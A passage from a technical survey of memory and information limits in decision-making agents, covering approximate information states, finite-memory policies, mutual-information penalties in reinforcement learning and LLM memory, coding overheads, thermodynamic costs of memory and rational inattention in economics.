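Subramanian and colleagues call a summary of the history an information state if it is as good as the full history at predicting the expected cost of each action now and the next value of the summary itself. An agent can plan with any such summary. The exact belief is an information state, but a much simpler summary may be one too. For example, if a machine wears out at random and its owner learns its condition only by inspecting it, the condition at the last inspection and the time since then form an information state.

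An approximate information state meets both requirements with some error. Let ε be the largest error in the predicted cost and δ the largest error in the predicted distribution of the next summary. Suppose that costs t steps ahead count for dᵗ as much as costs now, where d is a discount factor below 1. An agent that plans with the summary then loses at most

2(ε + dρδ) / (1 − d)

compared with the best agent that uses the full history. The factor ρ measures how much future costs vary with the summary. If δ is the sum of absolute differences between probabilities, ρ is half the range of the planned future costs.

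The proof compares the two plans backward in time. Each step adds at most ε to the error in the planned cost from the current cost and at most dρδ from the prediction, and discounting keeps the total finite. The factor 2 arises because the agent may overestimate the cost of its best option and underestimate the cost of another.

This bound can be useless when the future matters a lot. Suppose costs are between 0 and 1 and both errors are 0.01. With d = 0.95, the agent looks about 20 steps ahead, and the bound is at most 4.2, while the largest possible loss is 20. With d = 0.99, the bound can be as high as 101, although no policy can lose more than 100.

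Subramanian and colleagues also derive a version of the bound for an agent that keeps an approximate belief close to the exact one after every history. This version improves on an earlier bound by a factor of 1/(1 − d). But at d = 0.95, it is below the largest possible loss only if the total error in the belief is always less than 0.017. With two states, the belief in left must always be accurate to within 0.009.

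A summary can also add no loss even when the bound is large. In the two-state task with equal losses, an agent that remembers only the latest reading does as well as an exact reasoner. After a "left" reading, it expects to be wrong with probability 0.2 if it names left. Depending on earlier readings, the true probability can be as high as 0.435, so ε is 0.235 and the bound is 9.4 at d = 0.95. The summary adds no loss because the agent only needs to know which action is better, whereas the bound depends on how accurately it predicts each action's loss.

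For designers who don't have probabilities, *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) replaces predicted distributions with sets of possible outcomes, measures how far apart the sets are, and obtains a similar bound on the worst-case loss.

### Remembering only recent observations

If the agent forgets old errors, it should also be able to forget old observations. Fox gives the example of agents that played Atari games successfully using only the four latest screen frames. *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (Kara and Yüksel, 2020) studies an agent that keeps the last N steps of observations and actions. The agent starts from a fixed guess about the state N steps ago and updates it exactly, using the observations and actions it kept.

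The loss depends on how quickly two agents with different starting beliefs come to agree when they see the same observations. Kara and Yüksel bound the rate by

α = (1 − η)(2 − η_S)

where η is the mixing rate of the state, taken for the worst action, and η_S is the same measure of overlap for the sensor's readings. If α is below 1 and future costs count for little enough, the loss is at most a constant times (αd)ᴺ. Earlier work had shown that some finite window comes close to the optimum for long-run average costs, but not how long it had to be.

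In the two-state example, η and η_S are both 0.4, so α = 0.96. Based on this bound on forgetting alone, a window of 57 steps is needed to reduce the effect of the starting belief to a tenth, and there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ such windows. The agent actually forgets much faster. When wrongly naming left had the higher loss, remembering four readings was hardly better than remembering two.

The conditions are also restrictive. One of Kara and Yüksel's theorems applies to the two-state example only if d is below 0.76, so the agent looks at most about four steps ahead. The theorem with the exponential rate requires d < 1/(4L + 1), where L measures how strongly a change in the current belief affects the distribution of the next belief. Even with L = 1, d must be below 0.2.

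A better sensor can invalidate the guarantee. If the sensor in the example were right with probability 0.95 instead of 0.8, α would rise to 1.14, even though more accurate readings should make old ones less important. Kara and Yüksel's example with Gaussian noise has the same problem. When the noise in the state is half as large as the largest predictable movement, the condition holds only if the sensor's noise is at least about 20 times its largest signal. They note that agents can forget their starting beliefs either because the state mixes or because the observations are informative. Their explicit rate depends on mixing, and arguments from informative observations usually give no rate.

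### Counting bits and counting states

Limiting an agent to m memory states also limits it to at most log₂ m bits of information per step, but limiting the information doesn't limit the number of states. Suppose an agent has to name one of 1,024 equally likely items and is penalised equally for every mistake. With any finite penalty per bit of information, the best policy uses all 1,024 names, because the items differ only in their labels. The agent needs only 0.53 bits to be right 10% of the time. An agent with two memory states can use up to one bit, but it can be right at most twice in 1,024 attempts on average.

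An engineer therefore can't use a penalty on information to decide how much hardware to build. Fox and Tishby's agents face both an information penalty and a limit on the number of memory states, and a low penalty can't make up for having too few states.

Counting memory states doesn't distinguish a memory that rarely changes from one that stores new information at every step. Hellman and Cover's three-state agent needs 0.007 bits per step from its sensor when it leaves an end state with probability 0.01. An agent that copied a fresh three-way reading into the same three states at every step could need 1.58 bits per step. A penalty on information from the sensor would distinguish the two agents.

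Even a small memory can be hard to optimise. With two possible observations and two actions, there are about a million deterministic controllers with four memory states. Adding one bit of memory gives eight states and about 7 × 10¹⁶ controllers. Allowing random rules makes the search continuous, but it can still get stuck, as it did in the fair-bit example with only two memory states.

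## Learning what to remember from experience

The methods so far assume a designer who knows the transition probabilities, the sensor and the costs, or at least has a belief about them. An agent that learns from experience has only a record of its observations, actions and costs. It can estimate the average cost directly from this record. The information I(O;A) is harder to estimate because it depends on how often the agent takes each action across all its observations.

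Counting how often each observation and action occur together gives an estimate of the information an agent uses that is too high on average. With 100 possible observations, 10 actions and 10,000 samples, an agent whose actions had nothing to do with its observations would appear to use about 0.045 nats. Counting doesn't work when the observations are camera images, because they almost never repeat exactly.

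### A bound that needs only samples

The usual solution is to replace mutual information with an upper bound, the average KL divergence of the policy π(· | o) from a default π₀. As before, this average equals I(O;A) + D(π̄‖π₀), where π̄ is the agent's average policy. The second term is never negative, so the bound holds for any default. The agent can estimate the bound by averaging ln(π(a | o)/π₀(a)) over the actions it took, because it can compute both probabilities.

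Suppose an agent sees left or right equally often and names what it sees with probability 0.9. Its actions then carry 0.368 nats of information about what it sees. With a default of 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right, the information penalty is 0.591 nats. If the agent fits the default to its past actions and reaches 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty falls to 0.388 nats. The penalty estimate should use fresh samples, because fitting the default to the same actions can push the estimate below the true information.

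### G-learning

When the default is fixed and the state is visible, learning needs only a backward pass, as planning did. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) presents an algorithm for this case called G-learning. The algorithm is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows why a learner should change how heavily it penalizes information over time.

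G-learning modifies Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total future cost of each action in each state. After each step, Q-learning moves the estimate for the action taken towards the cost just incurred plus the lowest estimate in the next state. The lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. If two actions both have a true cost of 1, and each estimate has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the lower estimate averages 0.718.

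G-learning replaces the minimum with the free energy of the next choice. With a learning rate α and a discount factor d, the update after moving from state w to w′ at cost c is

G(w, a) ← (1 − α) G(w, a) + α [c − (d/β) ln Σ π₀(a′ | w′) exp(−β G(w′, a′))]

where the sum runs over the next actions a′. When β is near zero, the update averages the next estimates under the default, which makes the future look too costly because the agent could do better than the default. When β is very large, it takes the minimum, which makes the future look too cheap. Fox and colleagues argue that some value in between must have no bias.

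For example, suppose two actions have true costs of 0 and 1, the default gives them equal probability, and each estimate has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The true minimum is 0, but the minimum of the estimates averages −0.20 and their mean under the default averages 0.5. The free energy averages 0 when β is about 2.9. If more samples halve the standard deviation, this β rises to about 27. The learner should therefore raise β, which penalizes information less, as its estimates improve.

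For any fixed β, the estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace. In practice, Fox and colleagues raised β in proportion to the number of steps. They tested the method in 100 runs of 250,000 updates on an 8 × 8 grid where the agent sometimes slid to a neighbouring square. When the costs were noisy, G-learning had less bias, lower average error and a better learned policy than Q-learning and three of its variants.

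These comparisons leave out the five preliminary runs used to choose how fast β increased for each problem, and the chosen rates differed by a factor of 1,000. In another test, the agent had to walk past a cliff, where each step cost 1 and a fall cost 5. G-learning kept further from the edge than Q-learning, because near the edge the agent has to rule out one particular move, which takes information. At the reported rate, β reached only 0.25 in that test, so even at the end each nat of information added 4 to the free energy, almost as much as a fall.

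### Learned bottlenecks in control

Later methods also learned the default and replaced tables with neural networks. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, trained a network to imitate the agent's average policy and penalized the agent for departing from it. They compared this with soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm that in effect uses a fixed uniform default. On simulated robots, the learned default led to consistently higher rewards when the robots had few joints, and mixed results on more complex ones. They point out that the learned default keeps the agent close to its past actions, which may not be the best ones.

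Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, let the default depend on what the agent already knows. A network encodes each state as a code z, and a second network predicts the next code from the current code and action. The charge for each new code is

ln φ(z′ | w′) − ln m(z′ | z, a)

where φ is the encoder and m the prediction. The agent is therefore charged only for what it failed to predict, much as if Fox and Tishby's price applied to sensing alone. It can also lower the charge by choosing predictable situations. In a driving simulation, agents with tight limits overtook fewer cars and left longer gaps.

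On a simulated walking task with 0.3 bits per observation, this method achieved a return of 3,562. A recurrent network with an ordinary bottleneck achieved 1,978, and bottlenecks that treated each observation separately achieved about 530. The 0.3 bits are an upper bound for every method, so the ones with poorly fitting defaults may have used less information. The compressed agents also performed better with missing observations, heavier bodies and slippery floors. However, Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that these agents often do worse on the task they were trained for.

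That weakness has affected how well these methods have worked since. *PID-Inspired Inductive Biases for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Control Tasks* (2023) added a bottleneck to a recurrent policy and found gains mainly where the policy already generalised well. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) attributes poor performance to giving the agent too little information about the state. It penalises unpredictable action sequences instead, and reports better returns and robustness than Robust Predictable Control on simulated walking and running.

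Bottlenecks are still used as baselines and as components of other methods. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023) uses Robust Predictable Control, limited to 2 or 5 bits, as a rough comparison. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) uses a bottleneck to learn a summary of the agent's situation, but keeps the compression weight small at first so that redundant codes can speed up exploration. G-learning instead starts with a large penalty.

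### Which histories can share a memory

Work from 2026 starts from the decisions that memory has to support. *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (Walsh, 2026) covers the simplest case, a single decision with fixed payoffs. In that case, the coarsest summary that never changes the agent's choice merges two situations exactly when they have the same best action.

In Walsh's example, an agent is 90% confident in two situations, but its evidence comes from a clean source in the first and a fragile source in the second. Acting is worth 0.5 in the first situation and −0.1 in the second, and checking first is worth 0.35 in both. If the situations are equally likely, an agent that remembers only its confidence should always check, for an average of 0.35. An agent that also remembers the source can act in the first situation and check in the second, which raises the average to 0.425.

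*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents that answer questions about long conversations. When a query q arrives, an encoder maps the history h to one of K memory states, and the agent answers from that state and the query. The distortion is the expected reward of the best answer given the full history, minus the expected reward of the answer the agent gives.

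The central theorem is that, for a fixed query, a group of histories can share a memory state with a loss of at most ε exactly when some single answer is within ε of the best for every history in the group. This follows almost directly from the definition of the loss. Even if every two histories in a group can share a state, the whole group may not be able to. For example, suppose only answers A and B suit the first history, B and C the second, and A and C the third. Any two of these histories have a suitable answer in common, but no answer suits all three. Deciding whether K states are enough for a given loss is NP-complete.

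The paper's learning algorithm, DeMem, lets histories share a state until the data show that they conflict. Its analysis assumes that the learner draws pairs of history and query independently from one fixed distribution. Over T decisions, with A possible answers, the total reward lost is then at most of the order of

T × ε̂ + √(AKT) + A × N × B

up to logarithmic factors. Here ε̂ is the largest loss that the algorithm certifies for its groupings, N is the number of different contexts it meets, and B is how often it must try each answer in each context. To resolve differences of 0.1 in expected reward, B exceeds 1,000. A conversational agent rarely meets the same context twice, so the guarantee has little force there, and the benchmark version of DeMem uses a simpler test for conflicts between candidate answers.

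On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, DeMem scored 0.911 with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model. Mnemis, the best competing memory system, scored 0.888. Ordinary retrieval scored 0.637, and giving the model the whole conversation scored 0.681. With GPT-4.1-mini, DeMem scored 0.920 and Mnemis 0.906. Both of DeMem's leads over Mnemis are smaller than the variation between runs, about 0.04.

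The share of relevant evidence that reaches the model tests the idea more directly. Under the same budget, DeMem retrieved 83% of this evidence, while retrieval by similarity found 66%. Similarity between passages was only weakly related to whether they supported the same answer (rank correlation 0.103).

### Memory for later actions

A summary of past observations that is sufficient for the current action may lack information needed for a later one. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability*, ask how little an agent must remember to reproduce an expert's behaviour over a whole task. In one of their tasks, a robot sees which side to grasp an object from and which slot to put it in, and then has to wait. It does the same thing while waiting whatever it saw, so it needs no memory to choose its current action. But it must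 remember 2 bits until the grasp, then 1 bit until the placement, and nothing afterwards.

They call two histories compatible if the latest observation and the expert's current behaviour are the same in both, and if they stay compatible after every next step that could follow both. If the slot will be visible again before the placement, histories with different slots are compatible during the wait, and the robot needn't remember the slot.

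Distortion here can be any measure that is zero exactly when the agent's action probabilities match the expert's. The main theorem concerns zero distortion and makes these assumptions:

- the expert has finitely many ways of behaving for each observation, with finite entropy
- the history determines the expert's current behaviour, so the expert has no private information
- compatibility is transitive: if h₁ is compatible with h₂, and h₂ with h₃, then h₁ is compatible with h₃

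The least memory is then H(Γ | O), the entropy of the history's compatibility class Γ given the current observation. A single memory achieves this minimum at every step. If the previous action counts as part of the memory, this entropy equals the information passing through Fox and Tishby's memory channel, because the memory updates are deterministic.

Transitivity can fail because h₁ and h₂ may have no future in common, while h₁ and h₃ share one that calls for different actions. The agent can then merge h₂ with either of the others but can't merge all three. If the three histories are equally likely, it needs 0.918 bits of memory. In general, finding the minimum requires searching over groupings, and Li and colleagues can do this exactly only in small problems or where separate upper and lower bounds meet.

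They then trained networks whose only memory was a discrete code, with a penalty for departing from a learned default. In one task, the robot handled an object with one of up to 512 hidden masses. The mass never affected the expert's choices, so the grasp required no memory, and the networks stored at most 0.10 bits during it. Another task required 2 bits regardless of the number of hidden conditions, and the successful networks stored about 2. Networks that also had to identify the hidden condition stored up to 8.71 bits in the first task and 7.49 in the second.

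Learning to store the right bits was much harder when the agent needed them only after a long delay. In the grasp-and-place task with camera images and a wait of 20 steps, ordinary training produced an adequate memory in 1 of 16 runs. Also training the code to predict the expert's future actions raised this to 13 of 16, and the robot completed the task in 65% of trials instead of 14%. The fair-bit agent faced a similar difficulty, since storing a bit doesn't help until the agent has learned to use it at a later step.

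Prediction also made the networks store unnecessary details. When Li and colleagues kept the prediction target throughout training, the code held about 2 bits after the grasp instead of 1. Phasing the target out before training ended reduced this to 1.13 bits in the camera version.

A network can also learn to predict its target without remembering a cue the agent needs. Suppose the agent sees a cue, left or right, and a later signal indicates, with equal probability, whether to match the cue or do the opposite. The expert then goes left half the time whatever the cue was, so the network can forecast the expert's average action without storing the cue.

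### When to make a summary finer

G-learning lowers the price of information on a preset schedule. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, uses the learner's own errors to decide when to do so. He groups pairs of states and actions in fully visible problems. The distortion between two pairs is

|c(w, a) − c(u, b)| + d × W

where W is a distance between the two distributions of the next state. It must be large enough to cover any difference in expected future cost that the agent's value estimates could imply.

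Rosas proves that if the estimates belong to the class for which the distortion holds, their largest error is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − d)

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error measures how much the simplification distorts the original. Once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error, further practice on the coarse problem achieves little, so the agent should raise β and work with a finer grouping. Because the algorithm uses an average distortion and the theorem requires the worst case, the bound applies to the algorithm only under further conditions.

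The table shows the first grouping at which each agent performed optimally. Sizes are shares of the original number of state-action pairs. Rosas computes the adaptive sizes from the information that the grouping keeps.

| Task | State-action pairs | Exact grouping | Adaptive grouping | States kept | Actions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms (navigation) | 1,664 | 95% | 32% | 37% | 86% |
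| Taxi (fetching passengers) | 3,006 | 33% | 16% | 67% | 24% |
| DoorKey (finding a key) | 1,165 | 20% | 13% | 37% | 36% |

The exact grouping merges only pairs that are equivalent for planning. The adaptive grouping can be coarser because the agent only has to choose the right action, without knowing the exact cost of every action. The split between states and actions also fits the tasks, since a taxi driver can pick up or drop off a passenger in only a few places. The reduction in information is modest, though, since the agent still keeps 9.0 of 10.7 bits in Four Rooms.

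These agents planned with a known model, and computing the distortion also required it. An agent learning from samples would have to estimate both errors, and Rosas leaves that case to future work.

### When the future task is unknown

Merging histories that require the same action works only if the agent or its designer knows which decisions are coming. Walsh's result holds for one fixed set of payoffs, and situations that can be merged under those payoffs may require different actions under new ones. Suppose an agent sees ten fair bits and must later report one of them. It needs one bit of memory if it knows in advance which one it must report, but ten if it doesn't.

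Li and colleagues measured this in a standard memory test, in which the agent is queried at the end about one bit of an earlier context. The required memory is the whole context until the query arrives, and one bit afterwards. DeMem avoids the problem because its encoder receives the query before compressing the history. The full history must therefore be stored somewhere, so K limits what the agent consults when it answers, not what it stores. For any one query, K never needs to exceed the number of possible answers, since the encoder could pass on the best one.

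A designer who can list the possible tasks and their probabilities can treat the task as a hidden part of the world state. The free-energy method then stores whatever lowers the average cost across tasks. But if the list leaves out a task, the method gives no reason to store information that only that task needs. For example, an assistant that expects only questions about travel would forget that its user is allergic to penicillin. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* therefore presents DeMem as a supplement to fuller, descriptive records.

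A learner faces a related problem even when the task never changes. If it merges two histories too early, it can't learn from its memory that they needed different actions. DeMem's learning algorithm avoids this by keeping separate statistics for every context outside its K states. Eysenbach and colleagues note that the most informative situations may also be the hardest to compress, and suggest that an agent could gather as much information as possible while exploring and use as little as possible when it acts.

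## Whether mutual information measures the right cost

Fox and Tishby penalize their agents in proportion to mutual information. Real agents have limited wires, memory cells, computing time and energy, and it isn't obvious that they use any of these in proportion to mutual information. Engineers, physicists and economists have each found reasons to doubt that they do, and some of these doubts have better answers than others.

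### Acting before the block is complete

Shannon's theorems connect mutual information to a number of bits only when a sender encodes signals in long blocks, and a controller can't wait for a block. Later states in a block also depend on the controller's earlier actions, so the sender can't collect them in advance. Silva, Derpich and Østergaard (2011), in *A Framework for Control System Design Subject to Average Data-Rate Constraints*, conclude that standard rate-distortion theory is not useful for control.

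Coding one signal at a time can increase the error a lot. If a sender describes a Gaussian number with variance 1 using one bit, rate-distortion theory gives a mean squared error of 0.25. A sender that handles each number separately can do no better than report its sign, which gives an error of 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.363.

An agent that uses less than a bit is worse off. In the first step of the two-state example, with a price of 0.3 per nat, the best agent used 0.473 bits and was wrong 27.2% of the time. On a digital link, a message with two possible values takes at least one whole bit if the receiver has to know where each message ends. The agent can average 0.473 bits only by sending nothing and guessing on 52.7% of occasions, chosen in advance by both ends. It is then wrong 35.8% of the time overall.

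Fox and Tishby reply that the link inside an agent need not be digital. *To Code, or Not to Code* (Michael Gastpar, Bixio Rimoldi and Martin Vetterli, 2003) works out when a noisy channel reaches Shannon's limit without coding. For example, a channel that adds Gaussian noise with a third of the signal's power can carry ½ log₂(1 + 3) = 1 bit per step. The sender transmits the number as it is, the receiver multiplies what arrives by 0.75, and the error is exactly 0.25. The two-state agent also has a matching channel, which flips each reading with probability 0.119 and so has a capacity of 0.473 bits.

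This works only if the channel's noise matches both the signal and the losses. A flip probability of 0.119 is right only when the weight on mutual information is 0.3. An engineer designing new hardware may be able to arrange a match, and evolution may have done so in some nerves, but an agent with fixed channels and changing tasks will often lack one.

### The overhead of a digital link

With a digital link, the question is how many bits the agent needs beyond the mutual information. Silva and colleagues show that if the link is the only route from sensor to controller, the average number of bits per step is at least the directed information. (Their original proof was invalid. Derpich and Østergaard (2021), in *Comments on "A Framework for Control System Design"*, supply a correct one, and the paper's other results stand.)

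They also describe a simple code that comes close. Both ends share a stream of random numbers. At each step the sender adds the next random number to its signal, rounds the sum to a grid and transmits the result. The receiver then subtracts the same random number. The rounding error acts like noise that is independent of the signal, so the designer can analyse the loop as a linear system. The overhead is at most about 1.254 bits per step. *Rate of Prefix-free Codes in LQG Control Systems* (2016) splits this into ½ log₂(2πe/12) + 1. The first term, about 0.254 bits, arises because rounding noise is uniform instead of Gaussian. The remaining bit arises because codewords have whole-number lengths.

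*A Characterization of the Minimal Average Data Rate* (Silva, Derpich and colleagues, 2014) extends the result from stability to performance for linear systems with Gaussian noise, one sensor reading and one control. In the doubling example, keeping the mean square at 2 therefore takes between 1.5 and 2.75 bits per step.

For policies in general, Li and El Gamal (2017), in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems*, give a one-shot code. Suppose the sender sees an input s and wants the receiver to take an action drawn from π(a | s). Let π̄(a) be the average policy. Both ends share a random number Z(a) for every action, drawn from an exponential distribution. Then:

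1. The sender finds the action with the smallest Z(a)/π(a | s). This selects each action with exactly the right probability.
2. Both ends rank all the actions by Z(a)/π̄(a), from smallest to largest.
3. The sender transmits the rank of the selected action, using short codewords for low ranks.

If the policy hardly responds to the input, the selected action is usually near the top of the list and the message is short. The average message length is at most I + log₂(I + 1) + 5 bits, where I is the mutual information between input and action. Without shared random numbers, R(D) + log₂(R(D) + 1) + 6 bits are enough to keep the average cost at D.

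Li (2026), in *The Optimal Constant for One-Shot Channel Simulation and Strong Functional Representation Lemma*, reduces the overhead of the version with shared random numbers. An agent that uses 100 bits of mutual information now needs at most 108, including a bit to allow for whole-number lengths. Li also proves that for large I, no bound that depends on I alone can have a smaller constant. But for the agent that uses 0.473 bits, the new bound is 3.8 bits, though one bit would be enough to copy the sensor reading exactly. Kostina (2026), in *Single-shot lossy compression*, considers codes that must keep errors within a set limit and have no shared random numbers, and similarly concludes that mutual information is a reasonable proxy for description length as long as the information content isn't too low. Many of the agents in the earlier examples use less than a bit per step, where the proxy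 is least accurate.

An agent can also code many quantities together at one moment instead of coding across time. Atay and colleagues derived their logarithmic overhead for controlled systems by applying Li and El Gamal's lemma at each step. Over a long run, this overhead is log₂(F + 3.4) + 2 bits per step, where F is the minimum directed information. For one doubling state with F = 1.5, the guaranteed rate is 5.8 bits, which is much weaker than the specialised result of Silva and colleagues. For 50 independent doubling states, F is 75 and the overhead is 8.3 bits, or 0.17 bits per state.

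These codes assume that the sender and receiver remember everything they have sent or received. They therefore justify a mutual-information penalty on sensing better than one on memory. With memory, the sender is the agent's earlier self, so the agent would also have to store the shared random numbers, or at least a seed to regenerate them.

### When the cost depends on the last action

Standard rate-distortion theory also assumes that the loss at each step depends only on the current signal and the current response. Abin, Gohari and Eckford (2026), in *Subjective Distortion*, let the loss depend on the previous response as well. In their example, a bacterium guesses which of two sugars will be available next. A wrong guess adds 1 to the loss, and switching on the genes for the second sugar adds c. The two sugars are equally likely at each step, whatever came before.

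Abin and colleagues let the agent get all its information in advance from a genie, so delay is not an obstacle. Even so, they find only upper and lower bounds on the information it needs. Their lower bound for the bacterium is the same for every positive c, because it treats the previous response as a separate free choice. The bound does not rule out achieving zero cost with 1 bit per step. But a bacterium that always matches the sugar has to switch on the second set of genes at a quarter of all steps, for an average cost of c/4 per step.

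Their upper bound comes from agents that respond to the current sugar and their own last action. It equals the transfer entropy that Tanaka and colleagues penalize, with the last action treated as known. An agent with a genie might do better by planning around future sugars, which is partly why the exact answer is hard to find. Without the genie, the problem is easier. Finding the minimum directed information is then a single convex problem if the state includes the last action.

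### Running a policy and finding one

Mutual information doesn't reflect how hard a policy is to compute. An agent that reports whether 100 fair bits contain an odd number of ones shares 1 bit with its input, and so does an agent that copies the first bit. An agent that receives the product of two huge primes and reports whether the smaller one ends in 3 shares at most 1 bit with its input, but no known method lets an ordinary computer do this in a reasonable time.

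The theory also leaves out the work of finding the policy. Even in a passive problem, where an exact reasoner never has to look ahead, the designer of a limited agent has to search for all the update rules together, and Fox notes that this search has many local optima. The agent then has to store the policy. In the horse-racing example, the memory holds at most log₂ 27 = 4.75 bits, but the inference policy for ten races is a table of 43,740 probabilities (ten races, 27 old memory states, six possible observations and 27 new memory states).

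So "bounded" describes the agent while it runs. An engineer, a training process or evolution has already done the planning, with far greater resources. This is coherent. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define the best agent for a given machine as the one that runs the best program for that machine and its environment. Finding that program can also be much harder than running it. But their definition counts computing time, because a slow program acts late.

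The free-energy principle is therefore a better account of a thermostat, a bacterium or a practised habit than of someone working out how to solve an unfamiliar problem. Gottwald and Braun's reply to the regress is reasonable for an observer who only wants to describe behaviour, but it doesn't help a designer who has to compute the policy.

### What physics charges for memory

According to Landauer's principle, which Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, erasing a bit produces at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. *Differential Landauer's principle* (2013) extends this to mutual information. As a memory loses information about what it recorded, it produces entropy, in units of k, at least as fast as it loses the information.

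Landauer's minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018) compares this with the benefit of one bit about where to find a hamburger, which is about half a million joules, more than 10²⁶ times as much. If γ were this small, Fox and Tishby's agents would behave almost exactly as if they could process unlimited information. Nerve cells and computer chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum, but his argument gives no reason to expect the excess to be proportional to mutual information. The 2018 paper suggests using the actual energy consumption where it can be measured, for example by counting the ATP molecules that a cell consumes.

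*Thermodynamic cost and benefit of data representations* (Still, 2017) examines which information is worth keeping, using an engine that Leo Szilard imagined in the 1920s. A box contains a single gas particle, and a partition divides the box in half. An observer who knows which half is empty can let the particle push the partition into that half, extracting up to kT ln 2 of work.

Let x be what the observer measures, m the memory it keeps, and y the fact that matters for extracting work. Forming the memory takes at least kT × I(x; m) of work, with information in nats, and using the memory yields at most kT × I(y; m). Each cycle therefore wastes at least

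kT [I(x; m) − I(y; m)]

The bracketed term is the information in memory that is irrelevant to y. The observer uses the memory after forming it, so information is relevant only if it predicts y at that later time.

For example, an observer might record which third of the box the particle is in. This takes kT ln 3, or 1.10 kT. Two times out of three, the observer can tell from the record which half is empty, but a particle in the middle third could be on either side of the partition. The average yield is therefore at most ⅔ kT ln 2 = 0.46 kT, so the observer wastes at least 0.64 kT per cycle, whereas recording only which half the particle is in would waste nothing.

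An observer that records nothing would waste nothing either, so at a single temperature this argument gives no reason to have a memory. The trade-off appears when the engine forms its memory at a temperature T and extracts work at a higher temperature T′. The net work is then at most

kT′ × I(y; m) − kT × I(x; m)

Maximising this is the same problem as the information bottleneck, a method Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek had introduced for compressing data while keeping the information relevant to another variable.

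In *Thermodynamically rational decision making under uncertainty* (2023), Still and Dorian Daimer worked out the best memories for engines with uncertain readings. Suppose a reading reveals which side the particle is on with probability v and otherwise gives no information. If v is above one half, the observer should have no memory until T′/T exceeds 1/v, which is 1.25 when v = 0.8. Above that ratio, it should use two memory states and sometimes store even a clear reading in the wrong one, because a noisy memory takes less work to form. At a higher ratio, it should add a third state for "unknown". If v is one half or less, the observer should go straight from one state, which is no memory, to three as the ratio rises.

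With v = 0.8, an exact two-state memory keeps 0.8 bits, of which 0.53 are useful. An exact three-state memory keeps 1.52 bits and makes all 0.8 useful bits available. But a memory with more states doesn't always hold more information. *The physical observer in a Szilard engine with uncertainty* (2023) points out that when at least 80% of the box is uninformative, a three-state memory holds less than 1 bit, because it is nearly always in the "unknown" state. The best memory can also change suddenly, as in Fox and Tishby's linear controllers. *Partially Observable Szilard Engines* (2021) finds gaps in the curve of benefit against cost where the observer adds a memory state.

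If the external cost is lost work, written as −kT′ × I(y; m), and γ is kT, then the free energy of a single memory update is the engine's net work with the sign reversed. The memory that minimizes free energy therefore also maximizes net work. Apart from the units, the same match holds for any agent whose cost is proportional to its remaining uncertainty, such as a gambler who wants the fastest long-run growth in wealth and can divide the stakes freely.

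For other costs, the engine and the free-energy agent can store different facts. The robot that had to watch for wet floors had much more predictive information about which wing it was in than about the floor. An engine that could extract work from both facts would store the wing first, while the free-energy agent stores only whether the floor is wet. Still's engine also begins each cycle with a memory unrelated to the new data, so the analysis doesn't cover an agent that carries its memory forward.

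### Attention in economics

In *Implications of Rational Inattention* (2003), Christopher Sims brought Shannon's measure into economics. He proposed that people have a limited capacity for attention, measured in bits, and used this limit to explain why prices and spending respond slowly to news. Economists call the approach rational inattention, and the model of Steiner and colleagues is its dynamic version.

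Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, applied the mutual-information cost to a single choice among options with uncertain payoffs. Their solution is the Gibbs policy with an optimised default, which avoids a standard objection to Gibbs choice. Suppose a commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time, and the company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. With a uniform default and equal costs, each option gets a third, so adding the blue bus moves a sixth of the commuter's trips from the car to the bus. With an optimised default, the two buses together still get half. A new option can also make an existing one more popular, because it gives the agent a reason to find out more before choosing.

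Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and John Leahy (2022), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, ask what behaviour would show that someone's costs really are Shannon's. They start from a broad class of costs, in which the agent is charged for how far learning reduces some measure of uncertainty. Within this class, two properties together single out mutual information:

- If the initial probabilities change a little, the agent still ends up with one of the same possible beliefs after learning, though with different frequencies.
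- If every action has the same payoff in two states, the agent behaves the same way in both.

Economists have mostly objected to the second property. It implies that only payoffs and probabilities matter, and that no pair of states is inherently harder to tell apart than any other. Dropping it leaves a large family of costs that still add up over successive stages of learning but can depend on how similar the states are.

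Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz (2023), in *The Cost of Information*, begin with the cost of running experiments. They assume that two independent experiments cost as much together as they do separately, and that an experiment with a 50% chance of producing no result costs half as much. With some technical conditions, the cost must then be

Σ βᵢⱼ D(Pᵢ‖Pⱼ), summed over pairs of states i and j

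where Pᵢ is the distribution of results in state i, and βᵢⱼ reflects how hard it is to distinguish i from j.

Mutual information violates their first assumption. For a state that never changes, one reading from the 0.8 sensor provides 0.278 bits, but two readings provide 0.461 bits rather than twice as much (0.556). A charge on mutual information therefore makes the second reading cheaper than the first, whereas a laboratory would normally charge the same for each test.

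### Similar and dissimilar states

The two costs give different predictions for an agent that has to say which of two equally likely numbers of dots is on a screen. For quantities such as the number of dots, Pomatto and colleagues propose that β is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the two numbers. In the table, both theories are set to give the same error rate for 50 and 51 dots when a mistake costs 1.

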